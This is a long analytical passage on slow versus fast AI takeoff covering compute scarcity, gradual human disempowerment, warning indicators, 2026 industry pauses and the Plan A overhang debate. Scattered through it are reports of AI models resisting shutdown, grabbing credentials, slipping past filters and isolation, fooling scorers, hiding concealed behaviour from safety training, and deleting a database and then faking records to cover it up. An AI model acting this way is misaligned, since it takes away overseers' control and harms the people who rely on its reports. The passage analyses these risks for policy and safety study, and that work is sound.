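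Demand also matters, because chip owners will put expensive chips to their most profitable uses. Suppose one chip can do the work of either two drug researchers, whose work is worth $500 a day each, or two bookkeepers, who cost $200 a day each. The chip would earn $1,000 a day in drug research but save only $400 a day in bookkeeping, so the bookkeepers keep their jobs even though AI could do them.

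Better software doesn't automatically change this. If the chip can now do the work of six people instead of two, it earns $3,000 a day in drug research and would save $1,200 in bookkeeping, so the bookkeepers keep their jobs. They lose them only when the best uses already have so many chips that another one would earn less there than it would save in bookkeeping. For example, if the extra research is worth just $150 a day per worker, the chip earns $900 there, and bookkeeping becomes the better use.

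Scarce compute can therefore protect human jobs for longer than the table suggests, as long as people keep finding valuable new uses for AI. It protects pay less reliably. A bookkeeper's pay can't stay above the cost of having AI do the same work for long, and that cost falls if efficiency improves faster than chip rents rise.

It also matters which jobs remain. If compute is expensive, AI is likely to replace highly paid office workers, who pay a large share of income tax, before it replaces cleaners. If a tenth of workers paid half of all income tax and AI replaced only them, income tax revenue would halve while 90% of workers still had jobs. Governments might also think AI surveillance and weapons are worth the price of the chips. Human influence over the state could therefore weaken well before most people lost their jobs.

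A chip shortage could also make the comparison with oil states more accurate. Owners of scarce chips can charge high prices for AI labour, whereas with plentiful chips, competition lowers prices and much of the benefit goes to customers. The government can then collect a lot of tax from a few large data centres, which is closer to taxing an oil field than to taxing millions of employees. The shortage would slow the replacement of wages but might leave the government dependent on a few companies for its revenue.

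People could try to protect themselves by owning shares in those companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, and cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landowners who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth. The landowners lost their dominance over several generations and mostly stayed rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

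### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat society as far too passive. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it.

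English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile and farm workers did.

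People can resist AI even when they are wrong about it. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank because customers act on it. For example, if the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, it may vote for strict limits on AI. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to change how AI develops.

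The resilience example assumed that people rebuild 2 points a year however bad things get. Suppose they instead repair 20% of the accumulated damage each year, because greater damage makes them try harder. Resilience then never falls below 60, since at that level repairs match the new harm, and the society can survive the 50-point shock. If people repair only 10%, resilience drops below 50 in the tenth year and keeps falling towards 20. The outcome depends on how strongly people respond, which neither Kasirzadeh nor Jedlička has measured.

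Jedlička's criticism applies less well to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, votes and revolutions, and their central claim is that these become less effective as institutions stop needing people. Resistance would then have to come early enough to work. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed scripts from them. In the tax example, a strike that costs the government 30% of its revenue before AI costs it only 2.5% late in the transition. Jedlička's historical cases are also weaker than they first seem, because he says himself that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived. The British government used soldiers against them, and those soldiers could have refused orders.

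Gradual change is also hard to organise against. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had clear dates and a known culprit, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. A slow fall in wages as a share of national income gives people no single event to respond to. Expensive compute might help people respond if it means AI replaces well-paid professionals first. Lawyers and journalists, who know how to get public attention, would then be among the first to lose their jobs, while most of the economy still needed human workers.

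Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that a long period of partial failure would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo most of the harm, such as social media manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, the decline would continue until they had lost nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period described in the first half of his post might be brief, perhaps only a year or two before much faster progress. Scarce hardware could lengthen it, giving more time both for damage and for the repairs Shulman expects.

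Shulman's reply works best when people share a problem and want the same solution, and less well when each person makes the problem worse by acting in their own interest. Suppose 100 companies can each save $10 million by replacing their staff, but each replacement costs the companies $15 million in total lost sales, because the former employees have less to spend. A company that replaces its staff loses only its own $150,000 share of those sales, so it comes out $9.85 million ahead. If all 100 do it, each saves $10 million but loses $15 million. The example assumes that owners don't spend the savings. Perfectly aligned AI could explain the problem to every company, but solving it would take an agreement or a law.

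No one knows how likely people are to reach such agreements. Kulveit and colleagues cite an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Christiano said in 2019 that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. These are personal judgements about somewhat different dangers, and neither comes from a tested model.

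Jedlička's best point against a *global* loss of control may be that countries differ. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems could soften the shock, and that China's government could restrict AI if it wanted to. People might then keep important roles in some countries but not others. He concedes that gradual disempowerment could still go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government might suppress the unrest.

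Kulveit and colleagues worry that cautious countries would fall behind. If a cautious country grew by 3% a year while a rival of equal size used AI to grow by 10%, its economy would be about half as large as the rival's after ten years. If scarce chips held the rival's growth to 5%, the cautious country's economy would be 83% as large. This smaller gap would put much less pressure on the cautious country to give up its protections.

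## Checking whether slower progress leaves time to correct mistakes

The strongest argument for a slow takeoff is that people will make their mistakes with AI early, on systems too weak to do lasting harm, and learn from them. Safety researchers can study each generation of models before the next one arrives, and companies find out which safeguards fail. Legislatures and courts, which usually need years to change anything, get some of the time they need. In a hard takeoff, the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody can stop.

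The benefit of slower progress depends on how the warning period compares with the time a repair takes. Suppose a flaw becomes visible when an AI system is 15 points on a capability index below the level at which the flaw is dangerous. People need three months to notice it and agree on what to do, then five months of research to fix it, for a total of eight months. If the index rises 30 points a year, they have six months and finish two months late. If it rises 15 points a year, they have twelve months and finish four months early.

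A chip shortage might not leave enough time for the repair, because safety research also needs chips. If the shortage halves the pace of AI progress but also stretches the research from five months to ten, the repair takes thirteen months in total and comes one month late. A shortage by itself slows both AI progress and safety research, whereas a developer that slows down on purpose can move chips and staff to safety work.

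Extra time therefore helps only under four conditions:

1. Signs of trouble appear before the danger does.
2. People recognise them.
3. Someone acts on them in time.
4. The repair still works on stronger systems.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that people can meet these conditions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in turning better AI models into useful products and in getting those products widely adopted, with the longest delays where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine.

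They also distinguish capability from power. A capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people decide how much access it gets. People could therefore keep control without first solving alignment, by using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what each system can access. They would not give important jobs to a system that proved unreliable in small ones.

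This describes hospitals and banks well, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they have trained them. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Good performance in small jobs is also weak evidence that a system is not one of the influence-seeking systems Christiano fears.

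### Degrees of loss of control

People can't reliably recognise a warning of lost control if they disagree about what losing control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that even two definitions negotiated by large groups of experts differ on this. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that deletes a database against instructions. The definition in the International AI Safety Report excludes this case because it applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control".

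*The Loss of Control Playbook* reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost. It used that cost to sort events into three degrees.

| Degree | What happens | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, below about $1.4 billion, that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
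| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that for inflation. They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

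Extinction, priced at $550 trillion, scores 100. The cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, and the $1.4 billion line is at 62.

On this scale the July attack was probably a deviation, since it caused little tangible damage. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control, although they say some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. Ranking by damage is sensible for emergencies that have already happened, but it works poorly for warnings like this attack, which mattered mainly for what stronger agents might do by the same means.

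The scale has another weakness for anyone worried about a slow takeoff. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both severity and *persistence*, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they lacked separate data and used the same cost estimate for both. A permanent loss of influence that did little economic damage would therefore score low on persistence as well as severity. In the earlier tax example, output tripled while wages fell by three-quarters, which an economic measure might record as no damage. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, but they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control ended.

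### Warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried to identify the signs themselves. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate attacks during the Cold War. An *indicator* is something to watch for, such as an army massing at a border, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators for AI:

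- *Scheming*: pursuing hidden aims while appearing to follow the intended ones.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- *Deception*: creating false beliefs in people.
- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, money or help beyond what people have allowed.
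- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training.
- *Drift*: gradually losing good behaviour after release.

By February 2026 they could give examples of most of these. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. In another, an AI learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and kept running right. Some of the evidence is weaker, because the think tank also counts security flaws in about 12% of AI-written files as goal misgeneralisation without comparing them with the flaws in human-written code.

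Warning signs can appear while systems are still weak, but testers may miss them. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models act covertly less often when they realise they are being evaluated, so a test that finds no covert behaviour is less reassuring. Other researchers found that models could learn to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible while treating everyone else properly. A tester who checked such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible ones.

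The think tank also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means indications have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 means incidents in released products are widespread, one case combines three or more indicators, or there is measurable harm. Level 5 means control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

These levels are hard to apply. The July attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents also took credentials, coordinated across barriers meant to isolate them and tried to fool their scorer. Those are arguably three indicators in one case, which would make it Level 4. A coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 is also hard to classify. The assistant invented over 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators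 in this case but describe it as isolated and quickly contained. They take no position on the present level. Officials who wanted to tie a particular response to each level would first have to decide how to classify such cases.

### What a slow erosion would show

All seven indicators describe AI that misbehaves, so AI that displaces people by doing its job well need not trigger any of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise this possibility and distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI, though none of their indicators would track the second. They compare it to the way Soviet citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to a party that came to exist mainly to preserve itself.

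Different signs would accompany the two slow routes to losing control.

| Possible sign | AI that secretly seeks influence | Obedient AI that replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, resisting shutdown, stealing credentials | Perhaps early on, though a patient system would avoid them | No |
| Bad results in safety tests | Only if it fails to recognise the tests | No |
| Wages falling as a share of income | Not necessarily | Yes |
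| Staff rarely overruling AI advice | Likely | Likely |
| Essential services unable to run without AI | Likely | Likely |
| Large economic losses | Perhaps only when the systems defect | Perhaps never |

Dependence on AI can be measured. An electricity company could switch off its AI for a day each year, under safe conditions, and record what stopped working. A hospital whose doctors overrule AI advice in 1% of cases could plant a few deliberate errors in the advice. If the doctors catch nearly all of them, they probably overrule the AI so rarely because its advice is good. If they miss most, they have stopped supervising it. Such tests would reveal a gradual loss of human control long before an economic crisis did, but they need funding while everything still seems to be going well.

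### Corrections that worked in 2026

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, said it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

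OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the best example from 2026 of how slower progress is supposed to help, because OpenAI found the fault before release and accepted a commercial loss.

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. In November it went further and delayed *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic says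 that no incident prompted the delay. This matters because some dangers may produce no early incident, in which case a company that waits for one would never act.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The case for slowing down depends on changes like these, because a delay would achieve little if everyone kept doing the same work.

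Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The blogger accepts that the company moved something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The pause is also partial, because smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

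### How competition limited them

A company that pauses alone can delay the most advanced AI only by as much as it leads:

delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the lead

If the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and loses about half its lead. If it pauses for six months, a rival catches up after three, and the remaining three months don't delay the frontier. Dario Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, no single company could delay the frontier by even a year by pausing alone.

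In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense for a company that expects a rival to take its place if it pauses, but it removes the commitment to pause when the race is closest.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a collective slowdown. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) summarises his three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, which may require exemptions from competition law. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement, above all with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.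 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

A developer that delays a model also risks losing start-up customers to a faster competitor. The September pledges unsettled some start-ups that build on these companies' models, according to the headline of Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

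The American government could remove much of this pressure by applying the same limits to everyone, but it has chosen not to. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, Trump said a few days before the signing that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

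In August, Siegler compared the mood among AI companies to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and they kept overtaking one another. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. thezvi reported that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google's new Gemini Neon was getting excellent reviews. The pauses delayed particular training runs and at least one release, but customers still received a steady supply of stronger models.

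Amodei now wants Congress to act, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, resident evaluators and powers for regulators to block unsafe training. It also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build its successor without human involvement. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, and suggested that the industry use this measure to track its pace. These proposals are more specific than September's promises, but none is law yet.

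### Whether repairs carry over to stronger systems

OpenAI's September incident came 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run. OpenAI had strengthened its controls, but an agent still found a way past one of them. An earlier repair, made in early July before the Hugging Face attack, had failed the same day. Each repair closed one gap in the agents' surroundings but did not reduce the agents' tendency to look for others.

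Retraining a model might remove its willingness to behave harmfully, but it can also hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a concealed harmful behaviour that then survived standard safety training. In some cases, the training taught the models to get better at recognising tests and concealing the behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the training had worked.

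A safeguard can itself cause problems. Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of AI agents, said in November that an Astra 6.2 agent had taken over the group, frozen its lead agent and locked his co-founder out of the main controls. The trouble started when the co-founder asked about an old security flaw and content filters stopped the lead agent from working as a result. This is one user's account, quoted by thezvi, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI failed to fix the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. But Astra 6.2, the released successor, did overstep its role in at least one company.

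The fixes most likely to last don't depend on knowing a model's goals. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where developers use a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with no access to a payment system can't empty an account, however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar restrictions. Both sets are vulnerable because a sufficiently persuasive system might talk someone into granting more access, and competition gives companies a reason to grant it even without persuasion.

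Amodei would use the extra time to improve operations, alignment and testing, and to study what happens inside models. Six weeks may be enough to patch software and improve monitoring, but probably not to learn how to read a model's aims, which researchers have worked on for years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be adequate for superintelligence. The evidence from 2026 supports his first point, but it can't settle the second because nobody has tested a repair on a system much stronger than those available at the time.

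### Smith's argument about pacing

The economist Noah Smith questions whether the debate about an intelligence explosion is useful. In November 2026 he claimed on his blog, Noahpinion, that pacing AI development can't help if an explosion is possible. He also claimed that steady progress may be just as dangerous as an explosion and hard to tell apart from one.

He reasons that if an intelligence explosion begins at some level of capability, slower progress only delays reaching that level. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. Once it began, human alignment research would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would decide its own alignment.

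That last step weakens his conclusion. If the AI decides, much depends on its goals when the explosion begins, and people can influence those goals beforehand. Two to five more years of research could make a big difference, though they might also achieve nothing.

Smith also considers only slowing the approach to the explosion, but a compulsory wait between generations would slow the explosion itself. Suppose an AI takes six months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The table compares no wait with waits of 14 days and two and a half months. Under an experimental rule, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days, and two and a half months is the middle of Amodei's proposed range.

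| Months needed for | No wait | 14 days between generations | 2.5 months between generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generations | 11.6 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| Ten generations | 12.0 | 16.1 | 34.5 |

Without a wait, the last five generations arrive within about eleven days. With the longer wait, they take more than a year, and people can examine each system before it builds another. Pacing can therefore restrain even an explosion, as long as every developer complies. After a year, a rival that ignored the longer wait would have completed ten generations, compared with two for a developer that observed it. Smith's pessimism is much more convincing as a claim about enforcement than about pacing.

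His claim about steady progress has better support. He notes that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. The takeover Christiano describes and the gradual loss of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe could both happen at that pace. Smith adds that technologies often spread quickly once they become useful enough, and cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. Purchases by AI agents fit this pattern so far. thezvi reports that they grew 80-fold in three months, though from a base too small to affect the wider economy. If AI became useful enough in many industries at around the same time, the long delays Narayanan and Kapoor count on would be much shorter.

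But an explosion is more dangerous than steady progress for people trying to correct a fault. In the example at the start of this section, an eight-month repair succeeds when the warning period is twelve months. At ten times that pace, the warning period is about five weeks, less time than OpenAI took in 2026 just to discover what its agents were doing. Smith concedes that pacing might work if progress is steady. If he is also right that steady progress is dangerous, that is a reason to slow it down, even for someone who thinks nothing can be done about an explosion.

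## Checking whether holding back now makes a later takeoff faster

A developer that stops training for six weeks still receives the chips it ordered, so it restarts with more hardware than it had when it stopped. If a whole industry held back for years in this way, the postponed takeoff might then happen much faster. An *overhang* is a stock of unused hardware or ideas that would allow a sudden advance once someone used it, and a large enough overhang could turn a soft takeoff into a hard one.

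### Which limit stores up what

| What people limit | What piles up | How it could be released |
|---|---|---|
| Research and new training methods, while factories keep making chips | Hardware | Someone runs a forbidden method in existing data centres, perhaps within days |
| Chip production, while research continues | Ideas | Someone builds factories, which takes years, or finds a method that needs few chips |
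| Only the size of training runs | Both | Someone ignores the cap, using chips they already own |

The first kind allows a more sudden takeoff, because software can be sent to an existing data centre in hours, whereas ideas that need new chips can't be used until those chips are available.

A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, explains why shrinking one overhang enlarges another. It assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, reached through a combination of spending, better chips and better software. Suppose takeoff starts after a gain of 10 orders of magnitude, and software could eventually supply 9. If hardware has supplied 4 by then, software has supplied 6 and has 3 left. If hardware has supplied 6, software has 5 left, and there is a hundred times as much hardware to run the AI researchers who will look for those remaining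 gains.

In the post's simulation, tripling how fast the room for more spending is used up before takeoff raises the peak speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Nearly all of this increase comes from the extra AI researchers, since without them the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post warns that some of its parameters are arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A commenter objected that the room for more spending keeps growing as the world buys more AI chips, so spending early stops some of it from building up.

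### What Plan A would limit

The most detailed proposal for a long slowdown would deliberately let hardware grow. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

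Under the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. From about 2030 they hold back software progress, and AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. In 2035 they stop at AI that outperforms the best human experts, then restart in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the governments would check on each other by having each country declare its compute and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters. Companies may still look for new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights".

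The plan lets compute grow partly because larger models may be safer than cleverer ones. A very large model can perform well while writing out its reasoning in ordinary language, whereas a smaller model might match it only by reasoning in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Chips are also easier to control than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, since governments can track where chips go or build controls into chip designs.

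Growth may also make the deal easier to accept. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and countries later trade compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. Plan A would therefore guard against a sudden takeover but make people dependent on government payments, a dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

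### How fast a broken deal could move

Tom Davidson set out the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He argues that a deal to hold off an AI takeoff should not let computing hardware build up over the next ten years. If the deal collapsed, AI could improve its own software on far more hardware than it would have had without the deal.

Davidson's figures come from the plan's own growth rates. From 2030 to 2033, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about fivefold. Over three years that multiplies it by 126, which he rounds to 100. Another year at that rate, followed by six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, multiplies it by roughly another 80, which he also rounds to 100. The second figure is less certain because the plan gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for those six years, so the seven-year increase could be anywhere from 20-fold to over 300-fold.

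The AI Futures Project estimates that a full-speed takeoff would take 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast, and the takeoff would take 1.8 months instead of 18. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own, steeper estimate, in which ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

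| Compute compared with 2030 | 18 months becomes, using the square root | 18 months becomes, at 5 times the speed per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | 1.8 months | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 5 days | 21 hours |

These divisions slightly overstate the speedup, because the original 18-month estimate already includes compute growth during the takeoff, and a takeoff that lasts only weeks benefits less from that growth. Allowing for this, the square-root estimate for 2033 is about 2.9 months.

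They also leave out every delay that more chips can't shorten. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gave the example of a task with a week between each attempt and its result. If 3 of the 18 months are spent waiting for long tests, physical repairs or decisions by people, then working 10 times faster shrinks the other 15 months to 1.5, and the takeoff lasts 4.5 months. At 600 times the speed, it still lasts just over 3 months. Such waits make Davidson's most extreme figure, "a single day", hard to believe, but a takeoff of a few months would still be a hard one by most definitions.

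A later takeoff could be faster because, by 2033, the consortium would have a public list of algorithms banned for working too well. A country that broke the deal could use them all immediately without having to discover any. Plan A would therefore create both kinds of overhang.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Let R₀ be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, R₁ the risk if a deal holds and R₂ the risk if it collapses. The deal lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of collapse is below

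(R₀ − R₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

Someone who puts the three risks at 80%, 20% and 95% should accept up to an 80% chance of collapse, but the limit falls to 17% for someone who puts them at 10%, 2% and 50%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Davidson thinks the overhang should bother optimists most. A plan that makes compute less scarce could cause an explosion that the scarcity would have prevented.

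### The threat to destroy data centres

Davidson had already raised this problem on a draft of the plan. The plan's main answer, as Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is *mutually assured compute destruction*. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side caught the other cheating, it could destroy the stored hardware before anyone made much use of it.

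Davidson doubts that this would work. Finding a violation might take days, and the cheating country could copy its models and discoveries elsewhere before the bombs fell. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown controls or sent troops to defend the data centres. And if a third power such as Europe had data centres within China's reach but not America's, America would have to trust China to destroy them.

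His greatest worry is that a government would decide not to strike. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If China struck, it would lose its own data centres too. It would also fall further behind America, because each country's chips in storage, safe from attack, are proportional to what it owned before the deal. China's compute would drop from more than half of America's in 2040 to a tenth after the destruction. The attack would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly.

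As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but people would have to give AI control of weapons to avoid losing control of AI.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* later listed Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. The threat works if destruction is likely enough to make cheating a bad bet, even if it isn't certain. How likely destruction is depends on how easily a country could cheat unnoticed.

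### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published several models of such agreements. They all use one equation for progress:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^½

*F* is capability, *K* is a developer's compute, and *x* is the share of that compute used for capability research. φ(*F*) rises with capability because better AI speeds up research. The 18-month takeoff and several other inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results describe its scenario and are not independent forecasts.

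*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that, in its model, a laboratory that waits a year to start capability research can follow the full-speed path, one year late, with one eighth of its compute instead of half. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory has four times as much, and one eighth of that equals half the original amount. Its compute then keeps growing at the same rate, so one eighth is enough for the rest of the path.

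Gan proposes this as a way to make AI safer. A lab could spend the first months only on safety research, then follow the usual path with a small share of its compute and use most of the rest for safety. In his scenario, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough to meet the regulator's limits. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

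A laboratory that breaks a pause benefits from the same arithmetic. The table shows two ways to break one, depending on whether the laboratory wants to stay hidden or move fast.

| Length of the pause so far | Share of compute needed to repeat the 18-month path | Time needed if it uses half its compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 18 months |
| 1 year | 12.5% | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 3.1% | 6.5 months |
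| 3 years | 0.8% | 3.6 months |

If inspectors can account for all but 5% of a laboratory's compute, they would easily notice at the start of the pause that half of it had gone to secret research. After about 20 months, the same project would need so little compute that it would fit within their margin of error, and they could miss it even though their inspections were as accurate as before.

Inspectors still have many chances to find a project that stays this small, because it takes the full 18 months, and staff might report it. Inspectors could also set their permitted error as an absolute amount of compute instead of a percentage. But if each laboratory owns 64 times as many chips after three years, inspectors have to become 64 times as precise to keep the same absolute error.

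### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the equation to two countries, one of which is six months behind. Both stop capability research. If the follower secretly starts again on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. That is twice its original lag because it begins by mostly copying the leader, and as it catches up there is less left to copy. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months. The gap between the countries looks the same throughout the pause, but the longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to respond once it cheats.

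Gan then asks when cheating stops being worthwhile. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. A country that is caught ends up in the race. With a probability *p* of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than cooperation once *p* reaches 32%, so inspectors don't have to be nearly perfect. But when the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to search harder, at greater cost, to reach the same 32%.

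Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. In the example, inspections become too expensive after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much.

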